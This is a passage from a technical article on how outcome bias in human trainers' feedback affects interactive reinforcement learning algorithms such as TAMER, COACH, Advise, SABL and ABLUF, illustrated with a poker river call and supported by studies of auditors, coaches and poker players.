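After a loss, the chance of winning the next such call is about 28.6%, still above the break-even point of 25%, and the call is worth about 7 chips, compared with about 17 after a win. A sensible trainer would therefore keep pressing "good" after a loss, with slightly less confidence. The estimated value drops just below zero only after four losing calls in a row.

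Baron and Hershey also note that judging by results makes more sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. This matters little for a poker program, because its designers can show the trainer all the information behind each decision. Relying on results makes the most sense when the trainer cannot estimate the odds at all and has little else to go on, but even then the trainer needs hundreds of similar hands before the results become trustworthy.

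### A failed replication and a failed remedy

Not every outcome effect has replicated. In 2010 Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported that chance results swayed people's ratings of how ethical a decision was, especially when they could identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues repeated one of the paper's studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025), and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who worked on both papers, wrote that he had lost faith in the 2010 paper's claims. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected the data for their joint papers. Ratings of decision quality rest on separate data, so the failure to replicate one study of ethical judgements does not undermine them. It is still a reason not to assume that results distort every kind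 of judgement.

The effect has held up among professional auditors. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit seniors from two large international firms to evaluate Sam, a fictional junior colleague. Sam noticed that a division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce had shrunk by about 20%, and went over budget to investigate. The seniors rated his performance at 3.26 on a scale from −5 to 5 when he found a significant error in the accounts, and at 1.65 when the same investigation found an innocent explanation.

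Brazel and colleagues hoped that a written explanation would help. Half the seniors saw a note in the budget file that described the inconsistency, cited the professional standards that called for extra testing and listed what Sam had done. The gap between the ratings was 1.54 points without the note and 1.68 with it. The note may have made the seniors somewhat more willing to see the extra hours as a normal cost of an audit, but their ratings of Sam did not improve. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, consulting the supervisor during the investigation did not remove the effect either.

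The test of the remedy was imperfect because about a fifth of the seniors later answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen a detailed explanation. The seniors were also rating "overall performance", and finding an error helps the audit team, so part of the gap may reflect the value of what Sam found. A trainer's "good" button is ambiguous in the same way, since someone who presses it after a seven arrives may be praising the call or may just be pleased to win the pot.

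### Learning from one's own results

A trainer who does not know the odds has to learn them by watching hands, and chance slows this learning even for a trainer who does not want to praise luck. In *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies* (2005), Ido Erev and Greg Barron discuss experiments in which people repeatedly choose between two buttons and learn the payoffs only by trying them. People soon prefer a button that always pays 11 to one that always pays 10. If the better button instead pays 1 or 21 with equal chances, it still averages 11, but people choose it much less consistently. Psychologists call this the payoff variability effect.

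Some of the difficulty comes from the same noise that slowed the chip counter in the river example. A person who relies on only the last few results cannot average out that noise, however long the experiment lasts. These experiments test how people learn unknown payoffs, so they do not show how someone who already knows the odds would rate a decision.

Results can mislead people even when they have good information. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) describes an experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most started with the better one. After a bad result, 23% of students switched to the worse investment for the second round, compared with 2% after a good result. Students also rated their own decision more favourably when it had paid off. A trainer who reacted this way would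 disapprove of a good action after an unlucky result.

People make a similar mistake when they judge performance as a whole. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

### Luck in sport and at the poker table

Data from sport can test whether people still judge decisions by results outside the laboratory, where money and careers depend on the judgement. The test needs successes and failures that differ only by luck, and these are hard to find.

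Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, found people in football who judge decisions by results. A shot that hits a post may bounce into the goal or back into play, and the player has almost no control over which. Gauriot and Page compared players whose shots went in off the post with players whose shots from similar positions stayed out. In *Skill vs luck*, their article about the work in The Conversation, they give the number of such shots as more than 13,000. The matches were played in England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2006 and 2016.

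According to UTS (2019), the university where Page was a professor, the lucky scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them higher. The two groups did not differ significantly in average performance. A lucky goal helped a player more if it was critical to the match result or if the player was not yet well established.

A journalist rating a player's contribution to the match may reasonably count a lucky goal, because a goal is valuable however it came about. Giving the scorer extra playing time is harder to justify, since a bounce off the post does not predict how well the player will perform next week. A manager might still have other reasons to do so, such as rewarding a popular player or making use of the player's new confidence.

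Lefgren and colleagues studied how coaches judge their own strategies. In American football, they used 5,661 games over 25 seasons to measure how often teams passed the ball instead of running with it. Teams kept to their previous mix of plays more than twice as closely after a win as after a loss. The difference remained after close games, and coaches also changed their attacking strategy after failures by the defence. Teams with stronger records showed less of this bias.

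Their model shows how a coach who mostly reasons well could behave like this. The coach has two game plans, and the better one produces an average points margin of $h$ while the other produces only $\ell$. The margin $P$ in any one game follows a normal distribution around the plan's average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\theta$ be the coach's initial belief that the current plan is the better one. Leaving aside the chance that circumstances change between games, Bayes' rule gives the odds after a game as

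$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{(h-\ell)(2P-h-\ell)}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Once the coach knows the margin, the win or loss itself adds no information, so winning by one point and losing by one point should leave the coach with nearly the same belief. A biased coach updates on the margin but also multiplies the odds by some factor $k$ greater than 1 after a win and divides them by $k$ after a loss, so the odds jump by a factor of $k^2$ between the narrowest loss and the narrowest win.

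The same model can describe a hold'em trainer. If the trainer knows the odds, the last card provides no information about whether the call was right, so only the factor $k$ changes the trainer's confidence. With $k = 1.5$, a trainer who was 50% confident in the call beforehand would be 60% confident after a win and 40% confident after a loss.

In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price describes the later version of the research, which used data from over 20,000 games in the NBA, the main North American basketball league. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after, so the narrow result was a poor guide to how good a team was. BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*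 gives rounded figures, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which would imply a larger relative gap. It also reports an estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra defeat per team each season.

Opponents' free throws are a cleaner measure of luck, because the defending team can do almost nothing to affect whether they go in. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. This effect is small, but it can't be explained as a response to the coach's own strategy. According to the abstract of the published *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, coaches also revised their strategies more after a loss even when the loss was expected.

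*Replication* (2023) confirmed the finding in the NBA and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and professional American football, although the bias had weakened over time in some cases. The coaches' motives remain uncertain, because game records show a change of line-up but not what the coach thought of the old one. A coach who knows that a one-point loss means little may still change the line-up because the owner and the fans expect a response.

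The best-known field study of poker is *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009), in which Gary Smith, Michael Levere and Robert Kurtzman examined the play of experienced online hold'em players. The players typically changed their style after winning or losing a big pot, most notably by playing less cautiously after a big loss. Smith and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to win the money back.

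That reaction differs from outcome bias and would affect an agent differently. A player who blamed the losing call would call less often afterwards, but these players took more risks. They were also playing with their own money, whereas a trainer may have nothing at stake. The study shows that a lucky or unlucky pot can alter an experienced player's decisions, but nobody in it rated a decision. If trainers who watch a big loss also become keener on risk, they might start to approve of loose calls they would have condemned before it.

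### Experience and training

Experience does not reliably remove the bias. The audit seniors in the 2019 experiment averaged 3.9 years in the profession, compared with 2.8 in the earlier one, and had carried out more staff evaluations, but the gap between their ratings was about the same. NBA coaches are among the most experienced people in their field, and BYU News reports that none in the sample was free of the bias.

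Some evidence suggests that expertise slightly reduces outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on medical decisions in which seniority weakened the bias, and stronger American football teams were less prone to it. These comparisons involve different people in different jobs, so something other than skill may explain the difference. Experience may also do little to correct the bias, because people who judge decisions by their results seldom learn what each decision was worth in expectation. A poker professional who has studied the odds is better placed to judge decisions, but these studies did not test whether such a person gives better feedback to an agent.

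Training can change how people decide in at least one related case. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, studied 290 graduate business students who had signed up for an 80-to-100-minute training session with a detective video game. The game explained confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), showed players how much of it they had displayed, and gave them practice problems.

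In a separate class, the students decided whether a motor-racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. A careful reading of the data showed that failure was nearly certain. Of the students who had not yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The benefit was not significantly weaker among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. The students picked their own training dates, so the two groups might have differed in other ways, but the effect also appeared among students who trained within a day or so of the class. Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice, and the game taught nothing about outcome bias. Trainers might benefit from a similar course built around lucky and unlucky poker hands, with the true odds as feedback, but this experiment supports the idea only indirectly.

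Another approach is to emphasize the decision-maker's intentions before people give their ratings, which reduced outcome bias in a 2016 paper cited by Aiyer and colleagues. Gino and Bazerman were two of the paper's four authors, so an independent replication would be especially useful. The approach is also hard to apply to a poker program, whose closest equivalent to an intention would be its estimate of the odds. Researchers have also explored changing the question they ask people who compare stretches of an agent's play.

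The most direct remedy is to ask for the rating before the trainer knows the result. Baron and Hershey suggest that, when a decision turns out badly, people reanalyse it from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time, but their own students found it hard to set aside what they knew. In hold'em, a designer can pause the hand after the agent acts and ask for the rating before the next card appears. The designer could report the opponent's habits separately, as averages over many hands, so that the trainer still gets the useful information from the results. Pausing the hand would not help a trainer who misjudges the odds.

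## What learning algorithms assume about a trainer's approval

A program that learns from a trainer receives only a record of which actions drew approval, disapproval or silence. To turn that record into a way of playing, the program's designers must assume something about why trainers respond as they do. Researchers developed the main algorithms of this kind between 2008 and 2020, each based on a different assumption.

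The river call is a useful test. Suppose the agent has called ten times, winning three hands and losing seven. The trainer pressed "good" after every win and "bad" after every loss, and stayed silent whenever the agent folded. Calling is worth 10 chips more than folding on average, so a successful algorithm would keep calling. The test is harsh, since real trainers probably don't judge purely by results.

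### TAMER: predicting the signal

Knox and Stone's TAMER system learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's signal for action $a$ in situation $s$. After each signal $h$, it adjusts the function to reduce the error $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered each action's long-term effects. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret the signal as an estimate of $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking the action and then playing as the trainer would wish.

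In the simplest version, the agent keeps a prediction for each action, equal to the average signal so far, and both predictions start at zero. After ten river calls, the prediction for calling is −0.4. The prediction for folding is still zero, because TAMER does not update on silence, so the agent folds. It would rarely make ten calls, because it stops calling as soon as "bad" outnumbers "good". That takes 2.5 calls on average if it calls whenever the predictions are tied. Silence after a fold leaves both predictions unchanged, so it keeps folding.

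Knox and Stone found that always choosing the action with the highest predicted approval was enough for their tasks. A good trainer steers the agent's exploration by continuing to disapprove of an unwanted action until another action's prediction is higher. Knox and Stone add that the agent needs another way to explore if the trainer does not know the value of certain actions, which is usually the case in hold'em.

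TAMER also depends on the trainer to look ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) points out that it learns a bad policy from a trainer who reports only immediate rewards. Looking ahead makes no difference on the river, where a call ends the hand. Earlier in the hand, a call costs chips at once and can win chips only later. A TAMER agent that received each gain or loss of chips as feedback would learn to fold at the first opportunity.

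### COACH: approval as an advantage

TAMER's predictions make most sense if a trainer's opinion of an action stays fixed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people instead judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour, and an experiment with a virtual dog supported them. The same mediocre move earns praise from someone who has been watching worse ones and criticism from someone who has been watching better ones. Their algorithm, COACH, treats the signal as the action's *advantage*,

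$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the agent's current policy $\pi$. If the agent calls half the time on the river, $V^{\pi}$ is 5 chips, so calling has an advantage of +5 and folding has one of −5. If the agent always calls, the advantage of calling is zero, and a trainer who thinks this way will gradually stop praising it.

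Fading praise can make a TAMER agent unlearn a good action, because a weak "good" pulls down a prediction that earlier, stronger praise had raised. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that set the agent's action probabilities, $\alpha$ is the step size and $f$ is the signal. Praise moves $\theta$ in the direction that makes the action more probable, criticism moves it the other way, and silence leaves it alone. The division by $\pi(s,a)$ stops frequent actions from gaining an edge merely because the agent receives more signals about them.

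COACH does not need every signal to be correct. MacGlashan and colleagues require only that the average signal satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ can be anything that is the same for every action. Luck does no lasting harm under this condition. A trainer who reports 150 after a winning call, −50 after a losing one and 0 after a fold meets it exactly, even though most of the signals for calling are negative.

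The trainer with two buttons does not meet it. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of calling, and let a single parameter control it through the usual logistic curve. The average change in that parameter is then

$$\alpha\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{call}} - \bar{f}_{\text{fold}}\big) = -0.4\,\alpha\, p(1-p),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average signal for an action. This is negative whatever the value of $p$, so the agent drifts towards folding. With chips as the signal, −0.4 becomes +10 and the agent drifts towards calling. Because a COACH agent chooses at random according to its probabilities, it also keeps calling now and then after a bad start, and so has a chance to recover from early bad luck that a TAMER agent lacks.

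A trainer who praises a poor action because it improves on a worse one is teaching rather than grading. According to work by Milli and Dragan described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a learner that mistakes plain grades for teaching always does worse than one that mistakes teaching for plain grades.

Shah and colleagues show that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Their version, E-COACH, restores the factor. They prove that it converges if the trainer reports immediate rewards, marks whether each action matches a target policy, or reports advantages. The original flaw matters little in poker, because a hand of hold'em is short and a chip won at the end is worth as much as one won at the start.

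When the signals are not the rewards themselves, their proof requires every policy that maximises total approval to maximise total reward as well. This condition fails on the river, where always folding earns the most approval from the two-button trainer but always calling earns the most chips. The proofs also assume that the same action in the same situation always receives the same signal, except where the agent's policy has changed.

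Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Their trainers give signals of −1, 0 or 1, which the program uses in place of the advantage. The signals therefore indicate which way to change the policy, but not how much better or worse the action was. The agent also always takes its most probable action, because trainers find a random mixture of actions hard to judge. A poker agent built this way could not call half the time with the same hand, as equilibrium play sometimes requires.

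### Advise: approval as a right-or-wrong label

Advise, the algorithm Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues present in *Policy Shaping*, treats each button press as a label on the action rather than as a numerical reward. "Right" means the action is optimal, and "wrong" means it is not. Each label is correct with a fixed probability $C$, the trainer's reliability. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows whether the action is optimal and that errors occur only in communicating the label to the agent, as when someone presses the wrong button.

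If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

The ten river calls give $\Delta = 3 - 7 = -4$. With $C = 0.8$, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+4^4) = 1/257$, or about 0.4%. After a hundred calls with the same share of wins, the probability is below one in a trillion trillion. Advise easily handles ten wrong labels out of fifty if the mistakes are independent, but here they all have the same cause and continue to be in the same direction.

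Advise also learns from the score, a safeguard that TAMER and COACH lack. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learner to estimate how likely each action is to be the best, then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the trainer's labels. After ten calls with three wins, the average gain is 10 chips, with a standard error of 29. On that evidence alone, calling has about a 63% chance of being the better action. After Advise multiplies in the probabilities from the labels and rescales, that chance falls to 0.7%.

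The imbalance grows with more hands. On average, the label on each new call multiplies the odds in favour of folding by 1.74. In the long run, the chips from each call multiply the odds in favour of calling by only about 1.006. Advise combines the two sources of evidence correctly if the precision assigned to each is accurate, but $C = 0.8$ greatly overstates this trainer's precision.

The labels would be useful if the program knew how often they were wrong. This trainer labels the river call correctly only 30% of the time. With $C = 0.3$, the same three approvals and seven disapprovals imply a 97% chance that calling is optimal, because disapproval from a trainer who is usually wrong is evidence that calling is optimal.

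Later work tries to learn $C$ instead of fixing it. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) estimates it during training, and Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, develop the method for groups of trainers, some of whom may be giving deliberately bad advice. The program uses the score to check the labels. If $P_1$ is its current probability that an action is optimal, its new estimate of $C$ for that action is

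$$C = P_1 \times (\text{share of approvals}) + (1-P_1) \times (\text{share of disapprovals}).$$

It then uses the new $C$ to recalculate $P_1$, and repeats. For the river call, the 63% from the chips gives $0.63 \times 0.3 + 0.37 \times 0.7 \approx 0.45$. If the program uses the same $C$ for both actions, further rounds lower $C$ to about 0.31, and the agent correctly concludes that this trainer's "bad" is evidence for calling. But after 38% of such runs of ten calls, the agent is behind on chips, and the procedure raises $C$ instead, so the agent comes to trust the trainer more.

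Yamagata and colleagues average the estimates over all situations to get a single $C$ for each trainer, which creates a further obstacle in hold'em. The two-button trainer is right about the river call 30% of the time but about the call with the nine and eight 91% of the time. If the two calls are equally common, the average is about 60%, high enough for the agent to end up folding in both situations. A $C$ of 30% everywhere would make it call in both. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating $C$ separately for groups of situations, which could reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in some of them. That would suit poker, although the program would need enough chip results in each group to identify where the trainer is unreliable.

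An agent can also ask for feedback only when it is likely to help. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a method that measures how confident the agent can be that the trainer considers an action correct, and asks only when that confidence is low. This saves the trainer's time, but the agent can be confident about the trainer's opinion even when that opinion is wrong. The agent could become sure that the trainer dislikes the river call, stop asking and fold from then on.

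### SABL and I-SABL: learning from silence

TAMER and Advise learn nothing when the trainer stays silent. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng et al., 2015) argues that this wastes information, because silence has a meaning that depends on the trainer's habits. Some dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes, so their silence is mild disapproval, while silence from someone who only corrects mistakes means that the action was fine.

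In their model, the trainer first decides whether the action matches a target policy, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The trainer then responds or stays silent. The probability of silence is $\mu^+$ after an action judged correct and $\mu^-$ after one judged incorrect. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Action | Approval | Disapproval | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
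| Correct | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ |
| Incorrect | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

The basic algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), starts by treating every action as equally likely to be correct. After each response, it multiplies each action's probability by the matching entry in the table, rescales the results and chooses the most probable action. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each "good" multiplies the odds that calling is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "bad" divides them by 9. After the ten river calls, the odds are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ to 1 in favour of folding.

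The silent folds also count, and their effect depends on the trainer's habits that the designer assumes. If the designer assumes a trainer who mostly gives rewards, with $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$, the probability of silence is 18% after a correct action and 82% after an incorrect one, so each silent fold counts against folding by a factor of 4.6. Six silent folds would outweigh the ten calls and send the agent back to calling. Calling is the right action here, but silence would eventually send the agent back to calling with the nine and eight too, where it is wrong. If the designer assumes that $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence has no effect.

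I-SABL infers the trainer's habits from the history of feedback. On the river, the trainer responds to every call, usually with "bad", and never responds to a fold. This looks like a trainer who punishes mistakes and says nothing about correct actions, so I-SABL treats the silence after folds as further evidence for folding. But the trainer may have been silent only because there was no result to react to.

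SABL and I-SABL treat every action as either correct or incorrect. Loftin and colleagues ignore the strength of the signal because an emphatic response may reflect frustration or the agent's overall performance instead of the value of one action. This protects the agent from a trainer's moods, but it also discards the proportional feedback that would have made calling look better than folding. Their model is built for trainers who make only occasional mistakes. The average error rate was between 3% and 9% in their own studies, where the right answer was easy to see, but the two-button trainer is wrong about the river call 70% of the time.

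### ABLUF: approval that fades with distance

He and colleagues kept the three kinds of response but dropped the sharp line between correct and incorrect. Their algorithm is called ABLUF, for adaptive Bayesian learning with uncertain feedback. It gives the trainer a preferred action $\lambda(s)$ in each situation and makes approval less likely the further the agent's action $a$ is from it. The probabilities of approval and disapproval are

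$$p^+ = \mu^+ e^{-\frac{(a-\lambda(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}}, \qquad p^- = \mu^-\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-\frac{(a-\lambda(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\right],$$

and silence takes up the remaining probability, $1 - p^+ - p^-$. The exponential term is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve that equals 1 at the preferred action and falls towards zero on both sides.

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ have nearly the opposite meaning from the one in SABL. The highest probability of approval is $\mu^+$, reached at the preferred action, and the highest probability of disapproval is $\mu^-$, approached at actions far from the preferred one. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly approval fades. The constant $\varepsilon$, which He and colleagues set at 0.01, leaves a small chance of disapproval even for the preferred action. The table shows the model's predictions when $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu^+ = \mu^- = 0.9$.

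| Distance from the preferred action | Approval | Disapproval | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |

(He and colleagues also mention a stricter limit, $\mu^+ \leq 1-\mu^-$, which would rule out this example, but the integrals in their algorithm allow $\mu^+$ to go up to $1-\varepsilon$.)

A narrower curve makes the model resemble SABL. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the trainer almost never approves an action one step away, while with $\sigma = 3$ the trainer approves it 85% of the time.

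ABLUF's advantage over SABL is clearest when neighbouring actions are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose an agent chooses between several bet sizes and starts one step away from the trainer's favourite. It receives approval 55% of the time and disapproval 36% of the time. SABL counts this as net support and may settle on that bet. Under ABLUF's model, the preferred bet would receive disapproval only about 1% of the time, so a rate of 36% is very unlikely if the agent has already found it, and the agent tries neighbouring bets.

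The treatment of silence is less convincing. If silence can be a middling verdict, as He and colleagues suggest, it should be most common at middling distances. The formula cannot produce this pattern, because the probability of silence equals $1-\mu^-$ minus a constant times the exponential term, which can only steadily rise or fall with distance. In the table, this probability hardly changes.

### Fitting the model to a trainer

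The program has to work out $\lambda$ from its history $h$, the list of all situations, actions and responses so far. The method of He and colleagues looks for the policy that makes this history most probable, but $\mu^+$, $\mu^-$ and $\sigma$ are also unknown.

The usual tool for such a problem is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which I-SABL also uses. It starts with a guess at $\lambda$ and weights every possible value of the unknown quantities by how well that value explains the history. It then chooses the $\lambda$ that does best on the weighted average, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In ABLUF, an exact version would have to integrate over all three unknowns in every round:

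$$\lambda_{i+1} = \arg\max_{\lambda} \iiint P(\mu^+,\mu^-,\sigma \mid h,\lambda_i)\,\ln P(h,\mu^+,\mu^-,\sigma \mid \lambda)\; d\mu^+\, d\mu^-\, d\sigma.$$

This is impractical because $\sigma$ has no upper limit, so the program has no finite range to search, and because the integral has no closed-form solution, so the program has to approximate it numerically. With 100 trial values for each of the three unknowns, it would have to evaluate a million combinations for every candidate action, compared with 10,000 for two unknowns.

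He and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. The program first holds $\sigma$ fixed and updates the preferred actions, averaging only over $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, which lie between known limits:

$$\lambda_{i+1}(s) = \arg\max_{\lambda(s)} \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} P(h \mid \mu^+,\mu^-,\lambda_i)\,\ln P(h_s \mid \mu^+,\mu^-,\lambda(s))\; d\mu^+\, d\mu^-.$$

The first factor measures how well each pair of values fits the whole history. The second measures how well a candidate action fits $h_s$, the part of the history from situation $s$. So feedback from one situation helps the program learn the trainer's habits and apply them in another. The program repeats the update until the preferred actions stop changing.

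It then holds those actions fixed and adjusts $\sigma$ by gradient descent, which means changing it in small steps that reduce an error. The unknown $\mu^+$ would get in the way, but it cancels if the program compares two actions. According to the model,

$$\frac{p^+(a)}{p^+(\lambda(s))} = e^{-\frac{(a-\lambda(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose the trainer approves of the preferred action 90% of the time and of its neighbour 50% of the time. The observed ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, while the model with $\sigma = 1$ predicts 0.61. Approval drops slightly faster than predicted, so $\sigma$ should shrink. A value of 0.92 would fit this pair exactly, but a single step from this pair alone would reduce $\sigma$ from 1 to about 0.975. The full algorithm averages such corrections over all situations and actions, and makes a similar comparison for disapproval.

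The program begins with a random policy. In each round it takes the action it currently estimates the trainer prefers, records the response, updates its estimate of the preferred actions and then takes one step on $\sigma$.

### The river call under ABLUF

To apply ABLUF to the river, let folding be action 0 and calling action 1, and keep $\sigma$ at 1. If the trainer prefers calling, a call earns approval with probability $\mu^+$ and disapproval with probability $0.01\mu^-$. If the trainer prefers folding, those probabilities are $0.61\mu^+$ and $0.40\mu^-$. Each approval of a call therefore multiplies the odds that the trainer prefers calling by 1.65, and each disapproval divides them by 40. After three approvals and seven disapprovals, the odds are about 36 billion to 1 in favour of folding.

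Here one "bad" outweighs seven "goods", so based on feedback about calls alone, the program would favour calling only if calls earned approval more than 88% of the time. With $\sigma = 3$, the starting value in He and colleagues' simulations, the threshold is 97%. The sensitivity to disapproval that moves an agent away from a slightly wrong bet size also moves it away from good actions that sometimes lose, and in a game of chance even an excellent call may lose one time in five.

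Fitting $\sigma$ doesn't solve this. Once the agent infers that the trainer prefers folding, it has to divide the approval rate for calling by the approval rate for folding. This trainer never praises a fold, so the second rate is zero and the ratio is undefined. The agent also takes only the action it infers the trainer prefers, so it stops calling and collects no further evidence about calls.

### Distance in a game of fold, call and raise

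He and colleagues tested ABLUF on tasks with a natural measure of distance between actions. The virtual dog chose one of six points along an edge, and the lamp had ten levels of brightness. A lamp one level too bright is a smaller mistake than one three levels too bright. Bet sizes can be compared in roughly the same way, but betting 100 chips too many may cost much more than betting 100 too few, and ABLUF's bell curve treats the two mistakes alike.

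Folding, calling and raising are harder to place on a line. The obvious order is by the number of chips at risk, with folding at 0, calling at 1 and raising at 2. Suppose that the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets 50, and the agent has a weak hand that would win only 5% of the time if it called. Calling then pays

$$0.05 \times 150 - 0.95 \times 50 = -40 \text{ chips.}$$

The agent could instead bluff by raising to 200 chips. If the opponent folds 60% of the time and otherwise always wins, the raise pays

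$$0.6 \times 150 - 0.4 \times 200 = +10 \text{ chips.}$$

Raising is best in this hand, folding is second with a payoff of zero, and calling, which is numbered between them, is much worse than either. A trainer who understood this would approve of raises, tolerate folds and condemn calls. ABLUF cannot represent such a trainer. If raising is the preferred action, the model predicts more approval for calls than for folds, because calling is closer to raising. Renumbering the actions would fix the problem in this hand but create it in others, such as those where calling is best and raising is a small mistake. He et al. mention bell-shaped curves other than the Gaussian, but any curve with a single peak has the same problem.

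The model also assumes that each situation has one best action, so an ABLUF agent cannot mix its actions when equilibrium play requires it. SABL makes the same assumption. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that several actions may be optimal, and the formula for Advise given above allows for this, but the version they use assumes that the trainer has only one in mind.

### Errors that point the wrong way

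All these algorithms tolerate some kinds of mistake by the trainer. TAMER and COACH average mistakes out, Advise and SABL give them a fixed probability, and ABLUF spreads them around the preferred action. These approaches work if the mistakes are scattered around the right answer. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) criticises this common assumption in the field that people are noisy but unbiased. The Boltzmann model in the title extends the exponential formula for comparisons, given earlier, to any number of options.

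Designers can choose an assumption that tolerates some error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an analysis by Skalse and Abate of programs that infer people's goals using a wrong model of their behaviour. A model in which people always choose optimally tolerated no error, whereas the Boltzmann model, which allows for random slips, tolerated quite a wide range of specific errors. But a trainer who judges by results can rank a worse action above a better one, as with the river call, and allowing for more random slips does not correct that ranking.

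He and colleagues tested ABLUF on simulated trainers that did not follow the bell curve, and it still outperformed the two algorithms they compared it with. They generated each trainer's response probabilities at random, requiring only that the optimal action receive the most approval and the least disapproval. They call this restriction mild, which is true if "optimal" means whatever the trainer likes best, as with the brightness of a lamp. In poker, the optimal action is the one with the highest expected value, so the restriction excludes the problem that hold'em was supposed to illustrate.

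Suppose a trainer sees the opponent's cards after every hand, including the ones the agent folds, and always gives feedback, approving if the agent chose the action that paid more on that hand and disapproving if it didn't. This trainer approves of 70% of folds and 30% of calls. After ten folds and ten calls in these proportions, ABLUF with $\sigma = 1$ calculates odds of about 19 million to 1 that the trainer prefers folding. This describes the trainer's feedback correctly, but folding costs the agent an average of 10 chips a hand, and more feedback makes the program more certain of this preference.

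ABLUF's equations do not include chips, so the program cannot detect the mistake. The same is true of SABL, and of TAMER and COACH unless the trainer builds the stakes into the signal. Advise can check the trainer's feedback against the score, but only a version that learns how reliable the trainer is in each kind of situation could make good use of the score on the river. All five algorithms would learn to make the call if the trainer knew the odds and approved of it before seeing the result.

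## Trials in which people trained agents

Experiments with human trainers can test the assumptions behind these algorithms. In most of these experiments, the same action always has the same result, so luck cannot mislead the trainers. The dog-training game that He and colleagues used is an exception, and it resembles the problem in hold'em more closely than the other trials do.

### Training a dog to catch a rat

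In the game designed by He and colleagues, a virtual dog waits in the middle of the screen and a rat appears at one of the four edges. The rat moves to one of six points along that edge, and the dog also picks a point and goes there. Each edge has one point where the rat goes most often. The dog is more likely to catch the rat the closer the two are. After seeing where both animals went, the trainer approves, disapproves or gives no feedback.

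He et al. compared ABLUF with I-SABL, which treats every action as either right or wrong, and with UCB, which does not model the trainer. Forty people each trained a virtual dog with all three algorithms, in a random order that they were not told. They moved on from an edge when they were satisfied with the dog or after 15 steps.

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It scores approval as 1, disapproval as −1 and silence as 0, then gives actions it has rarely tried a bonus:

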